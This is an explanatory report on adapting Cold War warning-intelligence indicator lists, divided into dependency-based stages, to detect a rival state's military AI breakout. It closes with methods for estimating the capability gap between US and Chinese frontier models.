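# Staged indicator lists for warning of a rival's military AI breakout

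## What warning intelligence does and what a military AI breakout would be

Warning intelligence tries to tell a government, in time to act, that a hostile state is preparing something dangerous. It took shape in the United States at the start of the Cold War, when Pearl Harbor and new long-range weapons had made surprise attack a constant fear. One of its tools is the indicator list, which names in advance the steps a rival would probably take before the feared event. Analysts wrote the first lists to detect preparations for war. The method might also help detect a military artificial intelligence (AI) breakout, in which a rival turns advanced AI into military power so quickly that other states cannot respond in time. No official list for that case appears to be public, so anyone who wants one has to build it from older warning problems and from what researchers know about AI.

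### What counts as a warning

Most intelligence reporting covers current events, but Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) treats warning as a separate job. Grabo worked on strategic warning for the US government for some thirty years, and the book condenses a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s. In her account, the current analyst turns each day's reports into readable items, while the warning analyst goes back over weeks and months of material and keeps odd fragments until a later report explains them. In 1962, for example, analysts noticed strange Soviet behaviour from early in the year. One group was watching Berlin and the Soviet Union and another was watching Latin America, and they mostly failed to connect what they saw until the US discovered the missiles in Cuba. Daily reporting can also mislead because the last days before an attack often bring fewer new signs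 than the weeks before, so a reader of the daily summaries may conclude that the danger has eased.

Warning intelligence produces a probability. Nobody can prove in advance that an attack will happen, because it depends on decisions that people have yet to make or could still reverse. The reports analysts rely on are also incomplete and sometimes false. Grabo complains that officials accept all this in principle but demand a yes or a no in a crisis.

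China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 illustrates the difference between an indicator, an indication and a warning. An indicator is a step that a rival should or may take to prepare for the event, such as massing troops near a border. An indication is a report that the step is happening. In 1950 there were reports of a Chinese build-up in Manchuria and then, from about 26 October, of Chinese troops inside Korea. A warning is a judgement, based on the indications and delivered to someone able to act on it, that the danger is probable. A US interagency committee reached such a judgement on 15 November, which Grabo calls substantial, though less clear and less loud than it might have been. The great Chinese offensive began on 26 November. In the days between, nobody halted the American and allied advance towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, or prepared defences in case the committee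 was right. Nobody can now establish who read the judgement or who believed it.

Grabo's axiom is that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that he has been warned. In *Warning Intelligence*, a short public text from 1987, she adds that he must trust the people warning him enough to act, and that warnings normally come as a series of increasingly definite judgements rather than as one final alarm. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, reached much the same view after sorting the ideas in the warning literature for the US National Intelligence University. He defines a warning as an explicit communication to a particular decision-maker, early enough to be useful and meant to persuade. He quotes John Bird, a former head of the US warning effort, as saying that warning that comes too late "is not warning, it is entertainment". A warning can also come too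 early, before any useful response is available, which makes policymakers less likely to believe the next one.

### From preparations for war to technological change

Indicator lists date from about 1948, when US intelligence agencies began writing down what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. Grabo links this to the crises of those years, above all the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The early lists treated the communist states as one bloc. During the 1950s analysts added special lists for Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Southeast Asia. The agencies later merged many of these into jointly agreed lists, with separate ones for the Soviet Union and China. The lists grew long because an entry like "mobilization of manpower" is too vague to look for, so a good list might break it into a dozen actions.

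Grabo describes three sources for the entries on an indicator list. Some come from logic and long precedent, which show that any attacker must at least provide combat supplies, move its forces or put them on alert, and issue the order to attack. Others come from the rival's military doctrine. The best come from watching the same rival in a recent crisis, preferably one that ended in war, because the war leaves no doubt that the preparations were real. Even in a major crisis, the rival may take only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and collectors will observe only a fraction of those. Grabo says plainly that ticking off items has never produced a warning by itself.

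Two of these sources are much less useful when the feared event is a technological shift. No state has yet carried out a military AI breakout, so analysts have no earlier case to study. They can still use logic to work out the steps a rival would take, but there is no definite last step. A government may pay for research, order a prototype and convert a factory, but none of these decisions is equivalent to an order to attack, and war need not follow.

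Much of the preparation is also civilian. Companies train AI models for paying customers and build data centres to run them, and would do so even if the country had no military plans for AI. A new data centre is easy to see from space, but it is poor evidence of a breakout because it is nearly as likely to appear without one (the likelihood ratio, covered later, measures this). National power also depends on more than weapons. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, lists three ways in which AI will affect security: through the resources that support national power, through deterrence and the use of force, and through a state's ability to understand and adapt to events. An analyst who watches only weapons programmes would miss much of this, but watching the whole economy would produce a constant stream of reports.

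The timing is harder too. Proctor points out that a warning about an emerging technology may have to inform research and budget decisions that governments must take years in advance, whereas preparations for an attack may unfold over months. Researchers at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that American defence planning has assumed predictable timelines for technological progress and that AI has broken this assumption, according to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*. This makes it harder to judge how early a warning must come.

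*Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977) is a closer precedent than the war lists. It examines whether the United States would notice a secret Soviet attempt to gain a major advantage in strategic weapons. Perry wrote the top-secret report at RAND, an American research organisation, for the US arms control agency, and the government released it only in 2025. He treated breakout as a process of deploying weapons to alter the strategic balance significantly, and he looked for its beginnings in development and testing, site preparation, production and training. A new intercontinental missile took four to eight years to develop and deploy, which left time to notice it. But satellites could not detect many of the early activities, and he thought only intercepted communications, defectors or spies were likely to reveal early production or the training of the first crews. If a new weapon could enter service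 without "rearranging large chunks of landscape", as he put it, the customary early signs of deployment might never appear, which is a greater worry with software.

Perry had the advantage that the arms control agreements of the 1970s limited the number of certain missiles and launchers, so the discovery of a large hidden force would have been unambiguous. No comparable agreement limits military AI, so an analyst has to decide what would count as breaking out before looking for signs of it.

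### The definition

A military AI breakout is a rival's move from advanced AI research to fielded forces that shift the military balance faster than others can respond. This definition was devised for warning. It keeps Perry's focus on deployment and the military balance, and adds a starting point in AI research and a test of speed. Fielded forces are equipped, trained and supported units, or operational cyber teams, that can use a capability in war. Most public evidence concerns the United States watching China, but the definition fits any pair of rivals.

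"Faster than others can respond" should be measured from the moment when the new force is obvious to everyone. If it were measured from the first hint of trouble, a good warning would give the other side time to respond, and the change would no longer count as a breakout. A breakout is a change that would leave a state behind if that state began responding only once the force was obvious, and the purpose of a warning is to let it start sooner. Whether a change qualifies also depends on who is responding. A new Chinese force might leave the United States enough time to adapt but leave Taiwan none.

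A lead in AI models is not by itself a military breakout. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers a world in which one state has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. It argues that the state would still have to apply the technology to gain power, at a reasonable cost compared with other means, and that the attempt could sometimes fail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a framework in which a military revolution combines technological change, the evolution of military systems, new ways of operating, and organisations that adapt. A better model supplies only the first. The size of the lead also matters. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which deals with AI far beyond human ability, argues that supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, not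 on crossing a threshold a week early, and that a rival who stays close behind is unlikely to lose its position.

Steady modernisation is harder to distinguish from a breakout, since a breakout could begin inside it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles that Chinese military journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. It describes a long programme in which China's armed forces first acquire modern weapons in quantity, then connect them through information technology, then use AI to manage the information and speed up decisions. The stated aim is a world-class military by the middle of the century. In the same articles, Chinese writers acknowledge scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI. A programme with a public goal decades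 away gives others time to respond, so it is too slow to count as a breakout. Some writers are more ambitious, however, and one professor at a Chinese military university writes of opening a new generational gap with the forces of developed countries. Journal articles may also be a poor guide to what military units do, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst would need to see a change of pace, because the presence of military AI work alone would show very little.

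Preparing for a particular war is also different from a breakout. China entered Korea in 1950 without any new class of weapon, and the signs were troops, supplies and diplomatic threats. A breakout doesn't require a chosen target. Perry, drawing on a companion study, noted that a state could use a marked strategic advantage for negotiation and coercion as well as for fighting. The usual indicator lists for war would therefore miss a state that built a force giving it such an advantage but kept that force in its bases for the time being.

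### The "wonder weapon" and the ordinary path

In the extreme case, there would be almost no gap between research and use. Mitre (2025) described this case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, speaking for himself rather than for RAND, where he works. He asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He fears the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyberdefences that a single first strike would completely disable the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a broader version that could also disable the enemy's command-and-control systems.

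Such a weapon would need no new factory and perhaps only a small team to run it. The time for warning might shrink to the interval between a model's training and its first use. Mitre does not present this as the normal course of events. The second problem on his list is a slower shift in national power, and there he cites the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. The extreme case belongs in the definition because it would do the most harm with the least notice, but it is a poor model for the whole indicator list. Expecting it can also be dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that belief in an overwhelming prize for the first state to reach AGI could drive an all-out race with serious risks for the United States.

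A breakout that involved physical weapons would require more steps, which can be grouped into five stages. Each stage has a goal but no fixed date, because Grabo found that lists sorted by expected timing could mislead.

1. Frontier model capability: the rival builds, buys or steals a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level in existence.
2. Automated AI research: AI systems do a large share of the work of developing better AI systems.
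3. Conversion: the rival turns general AI capability into a specific weapon, weapon design or military system.
4. Production retooling: factories change over to making the new system in useful numbers.
5. Training and deployment: units receive the system, learn to fight with it and gain the support to keep it working.

A cyber weapon might skip the fourth stage, and a state could begin converting the AI it already has without waiting for automated research.

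### Two hard cases

Suppose first that a rival has the best AI model in the world and no programme to use it for war. Under the definition, this is not a breakout, because there is no fielded force. CNAS's argument about conversion and the history that Mitre cites both support that conclusion, but it is more secure for some weapons than for others. A rival with a general model still needs design, testing, factories and crews to field a new aircraft, whereas one whose model writes excellent code may need little more than permission to use it in cyber operations. An analyst would also have to examine the evidence that there is no military programme, since an absence of reports may only mean that collectors have not found one. The case belongs under watch at the first stage, with particular attention to any contact between the laboratory and the state's cyber forces.

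A rival could field many drones running ordinary AI that dozens of countries could buy. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports a RAND calculation in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 superior autonomous jets, although the jets can kill nine opponents for every loss. The figures fit Lanchester's square law, a First World War model of combat in which a side's strength equals the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The jets score 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones score 950², or 902,500, and win with about 300 left. The model assumes that every aircraft can engage any enemy and that both sides fight to the end, which real air forces rarely do. Still, numbers can outweigh quality, and Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, reports advice that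 the US military look for ways to use AI to exploit mass.

A drone fleet like this could quickly shift the balance, but it is not a military AI breakout if advanced AI research played no part in creating it. It might well be a breakout in Perry's older sense, with the familiar signs of factories, purchases and new units. It would be a military AI breakout if a frontier model designed the drones or worked out how to build them at a tenth of the cost, because the definition depends on how the force came about, not on the software each drone carries. The two kinds of fleet could look identical from outside, so an analyst who saw either one growing that fast should warn before settling how to classify it.

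## Whether an indicator list should be divided into stages

Dividing an indicator list into stages makes sense only if it helps analysts notice a breakout sooner or judge the evidence better than one long list would. One reason to doubt that it does is that US intelligence agencies once divided their lists of war indicators into phases, then dropped most of these divisions because they could mislead. But those phases were based on the calendar, and analysts can instead divide a list by what each step requires before it can happen.

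### The premises

The argument for stages depends on the premises that a fielded force has prerequisites, that these leave different traces, and that some of the traces appear early enough for someone to respond.

A force has prerequisites almost as a matter of logic, since nobody can fly an aircraft that nobody has built. In *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an article from the CIA's journal, Patton counted as indicators only the major actions that the Soviets "must take before they are ready for hostilities". But the premise holds more firmly for what a rival must achieve than for how it must do so. A rival can steal an AI model instead of training one, and some routes need neither automated AI research nor a factory. Of the five stages, conversion and some form of training and deployment are the hardest to avoid.

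The US Air Force's *Indications List*, a declassified early Cold War document with 373 items, shows how different the traces of each stage can be. Its compilers expected atomic weapons tests to show up in changed weather reporting and in restrictions on flights and trains near the sites. At a base preparing an attack, they looked for heavily guarded crates measuring 5 by 5 by 10 feet and for large shipments of burn ointment. Different people would notice these signs, which is useful because a rival that hides one stage may fail to hide the next. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops and the equipment of whole missile regiments to Cuba. According to Grabo, the West did not hear even a rumour of their movement within the Soviet Union, and the United States noticed only because the force then had to travel by sea.

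Software can be transferred without a physical shipment, and one data centre can serve paying customers, AI research and weapons design in the same week. The traces of an AI programme will therefore overlap more than those of a bomber force, so the second premise holds better for the later stages than for the earlier ones.

The record is mixed on whether the traces come early enough. Grabo found that very few crises erupt without earlier hints, which can arrive weeks, months or even years ahead. Yet in August 1961 East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin almost in view of Western patrols, in the place where Western intelligence collection was thought to be best. Analysts had studied the available indications carefully, but the evidence pointed to a milder step, closing off Berlin from the surrounding East German territory.

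A military AI breakout poses a further difficulty because it could begin slowly and end suddenly. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) classes military-technological surprises as sudden hostile actions, but revolutions in military affairs as "tectonic transformations", which gather momentum over years or decades. The CIA considers traditional intelligence sources of little use for these transformations and thinks analysts do better with outside experts and unfamiliar kinds of data. The early signs of a breakout may therefore appear where warning analysts don't usually look.

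### Why the calendar phases failed

Patton described four phases of indicators. Long-range indicators were intensified efforts to acquire particular military capabilities. Medium-range indicators might follow a decision to make the country ready for any eventuality, or a decision for war that had not yet produced operational orders. Short-range indicators included alerting forces and moving them into position, and immediate ones might accompany the attack itself. The phases were meant to show how far the enemy had committed itself to war, and Patton hoped they would also suggest how soon the war might come.

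Grabo accepted the theory behind such phases, since some preparations plainly take longer than others. But she objected that analysts could not know in advance how long before an attack a given action would occur, so assigning it to a phase was of doubtful practical use and could be misleading or even dangerous.

Her first case is Czechoslovakia. Some of the Soviet units that invaded on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May. One regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition on 9 May, then had to give it back. The units stayed ready for more than three months. An analyst whose list put these actions in the short-range phase might have predicted in May that an invasion was imminent, then dismissed the same troops as a false alarm by July.

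In 1956 the Soviet leadership had to respond quickly to a revolt in Hungary, and its forces compressed all their preparations into a few days. An analyst who expected the long-range signs to appear well before the others would have been waiting for events that had already happened or would never happen.

Reporting delays made the phases even less reliable. Information about an action may reach an analyst days or weeks late, so a preparation that looks new may be well advanced. Grabo also reports that the agencies removed some very long-term items, such as a programme to build large numbers of submarines, which might have little to do with whether a war would begin later. By the time she wrote, most lists had dropped the distinction between long-term and short-term preparations, and analysts looked for any sign that a state had begun to prepare.

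### Stages defined by dependency

One step depends on another if it cannot be completed without something the other produces. For example, a crew cannot practise with a working weapon until someone has built one. A list divided by dependency sorts the steps by what the rival must achieve, but it doesn't predict when any of them will happen.

Dividing an indicator list into stages has some precedent. Part of the US Air Force list proceeds from developing atomic weapons to testing them, producing them, building up at a launching site, assembling a task force and launching an attack. *Indications of Imminence of Air Attack on U.S* (1952), a US Air Defense Command list, groups its indicators under weapons, ground facilities, effective use (which includes training) and immediate action. Neither list assigns dates to its groups. The lists show that analysts found the arrangement natural, but not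 that it produced better warnings.

Dependency stages would have worked better than the phases did for the invasions of 1956 and 1968. In May 1968 an analyst could have recorded that troops had mobilised and reached the border, and concluded that they could attack at short notice. That conclusion would have remained true through a quiet June and into August. In 1956 the forces still had to receive orders and move, but a dependency list would not have led an analyst to expect a pause between steps.

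Late reporting is a problem for either kind of list. News of a weapons design might arrive after news of the first trained unit. Grabo's remedy was a chronology in which analysts file every report under the date the event occurred, not the date they learned of it. Actions that seemed unrelated may then turn out to have begun at about the same time, which can reveal when the rival made a decision.

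Her objection to very long-term items is harder to answer. Part of it does not apply to breakout. She wanted to know whether a war was about to begin, and a submarine programme is weak evidence of that. A breakout warning concerns the force itself, so a programme to build a new kind of force is a direct step towards the event. But the rest of her objection applies fully to data centres, most of which serve ordinary customers. A data centre belongs on the list only if analysts can specify something about it that would be less likely without a military purpose, such as a sudden transfer of its computing power to a weapons institute.

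Readers can also mistake numbered stages for a timetable. Patton defined his phases by commitment to war but named them by their distance from it, so readers could easily have taken them for a countdown. An official who hears that a rival has reached stage three of five may assume that two stages remain and that there is time to spare. A report should instead list the observed steps and the missing ones, and state whether this particular weapon needs the missing steps.

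### Overlapping, reversed and skipped stages

Stages will often overlap. A rival might train its first crews on simulators while a factory is still changing its machinery, and its AI systems might keep improving the model long after engineers start using it for weapons design. Because the dependencies are between particular steps, work on a later stage can begin before an earlier one is complete.

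Activity from a later stage can also come before earlier stages are complete. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a 2 December warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means. They presumably have somewhere to store it, though no one can read it yet. This activity belongs to the fifth stage, but the capability that would give it military value belongs to the first and third. An analyst who watched for stage five only after seeing stage three would miss this collection.

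A capability that needs no factory is the most serious test of the five stages, and a real example appeared three days after the NSA's warning. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had existed all along. The companies told the US government first and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They added that "American labs are not the only research labs".

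Two private companies disclosed this danger so that others could defend against it, so it was not a military AI breakout. But suppose that a rival's laboratory had made the same discovery and told only its own government's code-breakers. Conversion would mean turning a mathematical weakness into a reliable way of reading messages, which might need a small team and a good deal of computing. Training and deployment might only mean giving the method to an agency that already had skilled staff and years of stored messages. Conversion would take up most of the time between discovery and use, and it would happen inside buildings that looked the same as before, with no production line to photograph.

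Some traces might remain. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, and no public evidence connects them with the December weaknesses. Still, more than four months before those weaknesses, anyone who read the post knew that a frontier model could do original work in code-breaking. This trace existed because a company chose to publish it, and a rival's laboratory could keep similar results secret.

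Defensive behaviour is harder to hide. The NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies urged organisations to switch as soon as possible, in a late-night statement that Tsai also records. Even without the later announcement, a foreign analyst could have inferred from this that someone had found something. The analyst would have had much less reason to infer that the United States meant to exploit the discovery, because a government that feared a rival's discovery would behave in the same way. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that there was also a 1 January deadline for the new standards, and that officials had said there was no immediate threat.

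The stages still apply to cyber capabilities, though in a reduced form. There is no production stage, conversion may be almost invisible, and an analyst has to rely on the model's capabilities, the movement of people and changes in the rival's own defences. Treating the absence of a factory as evidence against a breakout would be a serious mistake. Each entry on the list should therefore show whether it applies to physical weapons, cyber capabilities or both.

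### Compiling the list

Analysts can begin with logic, working backwards from the fielded force and asking at each point what the rival must already have. A fleet of new autonomous aircraft needs crews or controllers, who need aircraft, which need a factory and a finished design. This makes it easier to distinguish what the rival must do from what it is only expected to do. It also shows where the rival could take different routes, such as importing the aircraft's engines or making them.

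Patton suggested questions to narrow the results. Which steps would a rival take only, or most probably, after deciding to go ahead? What information would analysts accept as evidence of a step? How would they distinguish a precaution from a preparation? The last question matters a great deal with AI, because a state may rush a military project out of fear that others are ahead. Analysts should answer these questions before the reports arrive, when they have less reason to fit the answers to the evidence.

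Analysts can use the rival's doctrine to make the entries more specific. Chinese military journals, like those Wang and colleagues reviewed, can suggest which weapons the armed forces want and which units would receive them. Grabo credits most refinements in the old lists to growing knowledge of this kind.

For a breakout, a rival's past behaviour offers only partial precedents, such as how quickly it turned earlier inventions into equipped units. The compilers of indicator lists for war had better precedents. US analysts learned a great deal about Soviet mobilisation and supply from the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and they revised their lists accordingly. But even a good precedent becomes outdated, and Grabo warned that China's intervention in Korea, though a valuable case, could not be an absolute guide to forces that had since changed.

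Old lists can also supply candidate indicators. The US Air Force list included a decline in basic research alongside a rise in short-range military research, the merging of civilian and military research facilities, and the "freezing" of production designs for aircraft. All three could apply to AI with little rewording. A design freeze is especially useful because engineers who expect to keep improving a system have a reason to delay it, while manufacturers preparing for large-scale production have a reason to want it.

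A state can also develop indicators by studying its own programmes. Patton admitted that his colleagues had failed to produce a satisfactory list for missiles, and he expected to do better once they had more experience with American ones. A government that wants to know what traces a military AI project leaves could ask an outside team to detect one of its own projects. This would replace some guesses with observations, although a rival may organise its work differently.

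### What an entry should contain

Each entry on an indicator list for a military AI breakout should give the observable, its likely source, an innocent explanation and a probable lead time. The format is new, but each part addresses a problem the Cold War analysts faced.

The observable should be a single development that two analysts would recognise in the same way. The first item on the Air Force list, an unusual increase in budgets, does not meet this standard unless the reader knows what increase is usual. An entry should include the normal level or a way to find it. The Air Defense Command list limited its reports of technical developments to the first appearance or testing of equipment, because that one event would cover many smaller ones. A first test is also easier to date than gradual progress.

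When analysts name the likely source of an observable, they have to consider who could see it. Patton's colleagues planned separate lists for particular observers. Embassy staff in Moscow, for example, might notice closed subway stations and missing fire engines, which could support a suspicion that the city was preparing its civil defences. For AI, the observers might include engineers who read technical papers or officials who examine export licences, many of whom would never think of themselves as warning analysts.

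The innocent explanation is the best reason why the observable might appear without a breakout. Grabo told analysts to keep a worrying report until they had a really satisfactory "other explanation" for it. Writing the explanation down beforehand makes it harder to invent a comforting one later. It also guards against analysts who see every activity by the rival as sinister, and it can suggest a test. If commercial demand would explain a new data centre, collectors can check whether it has customers.

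Lead time is the time between an observable step and the fielding of the force. Analysts should give it as a range, state their reason for it, and never use it to decide which stage an entry belongs to, because it may otherwise seem to bring back the calendar that Grabo rejected. They should set the short end by assuming that the rival hurries, as the Soviet Union did in 1956, and the long end by allowing for a force that is ready but waits. They must also subtract the time a report takes to reach them. If a step comes six months before the force is fielded and the report takes four months to arrive, they have two months of warning.

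A sample entry, based on the events of December 2026, might look like this.

| Part | Sample entry for a code-breaking capability |
|---|---|
| Observable | The rival orders its most sensitive networks to replace their encryption well ahead of its published timetable. |
| Likely source | Public advisories, purchasing notices, technical observation of the networks |
| Innocent explanation | The rival fears quantum computers or another state's discovery, or is trying to meet an existing deadline. |
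| Probable lead time | From none, if the rival can already exploit the weakness, to an unknown upper limit |

The entry is weak evidence by itself, and the lead time is uncomfortable to read.

### Hard-to-detect items and ticked boxes

An indicator should stay on the list even if collectors are unlikely to detect it. Grabo's reason was that they might learn of it by luck, and an analyst who had never thought about it might not see why it mattered. Deleting every step that analysts cannot see would also hide the gaps in their knowledge. A secret order to convert a model for military use might be the most important step. If it stays on the list, with a note that no source is likely to report it, analysts can see the gap and collectors know what would be worth finding.

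Analysts with a long list may also be tempted to count how many indicators have appeared. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a Soviet catalogue from the mid-1980s of 292 possible indicators of a surprise nuclear missile attack. Many concerned activity in and around buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot, and the KGB assigned hundreds of officers to the programme. If each indicator had a 5 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, about 15 would appear each month on average with no attack in preparation, and an anxious analyst could find a pattern in them.

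Counting also treats all indications as equal. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner tested this with a sample of 28 indicators from a US list of 123. They asked five experienced judges to score, from +2 to −2, how far each indicator supported or undermined seven explanations, ranging from a premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Across eight of these indicators, limited war and guerrilla war had the most similar scores, so those eight could do little to help an analyst judge which of the two was coming. New code systems could be a protective step before a surprise attack, but they had several other possible explanations.

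The scores were opinions, and the study did not test them against later events. Its most useful result may have been finding that some judges scored the same indicator differently because they understood the explanations differently. Much of that disagreement disappeared once they agreed on definitions. A breakout list also needs agreed definitions, and its indicators should be compared against both "breakout" and alternative explanations such as commercial competition, steady modernisation and defence against someone else's AI. Indicators that fit commercial competition just as well as breakout are not evidence for breakout over competition, however many are observed.

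The indicators on a list may not be independent. A single decision to expand a laboratory could produce reports of new buildings, chip orders, recruitment and power contracts, and so tick four boxes. An analyst should trace such reports to their common cause and count it once.

Patton looked for patterns rather than totals. When some indications fitted together, analysts could use the list to see what else should be happening if their suspicion was right, and ask collectors to look for it. They could also issue a conditional warning naming the further actions that would make an attack look imminent. With a code-breaking model, for instance, an analyst might report that the rival's laboratory has the necessary skill and has lost several mathematicians to a military agency, and that the danger would be considerably more serious if the agency suddenly changed its own ciphers.

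## Frontier model capability as the first stage

Outsiders can judge how close a rival is to having a frontier model by its inputs, such as chips, data centres, money and researchers, and by its demonstrated performance, meaning the models it publishes and their scores in independent tests. Inputs usually appear earlier and show what the rival could build, but they don't reliably predict results. A developer with a huge data centre can produce a mediocre model, and in January 2025 a Chinese company that few officials had heard of produced a very good one.

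### What a rival could build

Chips are the most useful input to count because analysts can use the number to estimate what the rival could train. For example, satellite images and power contracts might suggest that a site has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of this capacity, the site performs 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. The site could perform as many operations as R1's training took in about 12 days, and as many as GPT-5's took in about 191 days.

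The estimates for individual models vary in quality. Epoch AI labels its R1 figure "Confident" and its GPT-5 figure "Speculative", and it gives no figure for many closed models. R1 is easier to estimate, probably because DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone could download and study the model. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as an online service, and Epoch AI's figure for it is also speculative. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, foreign analysts would know much less about their training runs.

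A rival's model capability may also depend on more than its domestic chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China achieves with its own chips, researchers and data from what it derives from the United States. The second category includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival that relied on these could have a strong model and few visible chips, but it would be vulnerable if the supply stopped. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

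Investment is easy to observe but a poor guide to relative capability. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, while the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 2.7 percent. Private investment excludes state money, so the ratio for total investment is probably smaller, but spending would still have suggested a far wider gap in performance.

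The same article reports an 89 percent fall in AI talent moving to the United States. A figure like that is some evidence of where researchers live, but not of what they work on. An analyst would learn more from finding that a few named researchers had stopped publishing or had left a company for a military institute.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) rated several of these signals for robustness, which measures how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts. It gave a "high" rating to trends in computing power, to capital investment and to the general shift of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates. The continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, was rated "medium". Predictions of specific dates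 and forecasts of economic impact were rated "low".

RAND made these ratings for forecasting AGI across the whole field, so they do not apply directly to monitoring one rival. Global computing trends are hard to fake, but a government can hide one purchase or one building. Sarma and colleagues also note that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for capability.

### Why test scores can mislead

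A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Sarma and colleagues think public benchmarks are failing as reliable measures, partly because models become too capable for them. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so close together that the test can hardly distinguish them.

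High scores can also come from familiarity with the test. When researchers removed answer options from MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it might have seen the questions in training. Developers can also tune a model for a particular test. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking differed substantially from the one it released. Even without prior exposure or tuning, a high score may reflect little more than skill at one question format.

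These problems can change an estimate by months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek's own results implied that the model matched American models about two months old. CAISI committed in advance to a set of tests, some of them not public, and found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one public mathematics test, but on an unpublished software test DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

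### The gap between the best US and Chinese models

On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the American frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched or beat its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

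The length of the gap depends on the end date used. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It would be 52 days if measured to the model's unveiling, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) dates to 23 October. By December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Raschka's comparison leaves out any Chinese model whose weights remain private, so the real gap could be smaller.

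Companies release models at irregular intervals, so any gap measured in months is approximate. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 describes three ways to estimate it. An analyst can match the trailing model to the next frontier model above it, which understates the gap, or to the next one below, which overstates it. scaling01 prefers the third, which is to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' models and compare the lines. Raschka uses the first method.

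CAISI compares models using a technique that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a unit better succeeds about 73 percent of the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit the test results, which puts every model on one scale. It then plots the models by release date, fits a trend line to each country's leading models, and measures how many months separate the lines. In the spring of 2026 the gap was about eight months.

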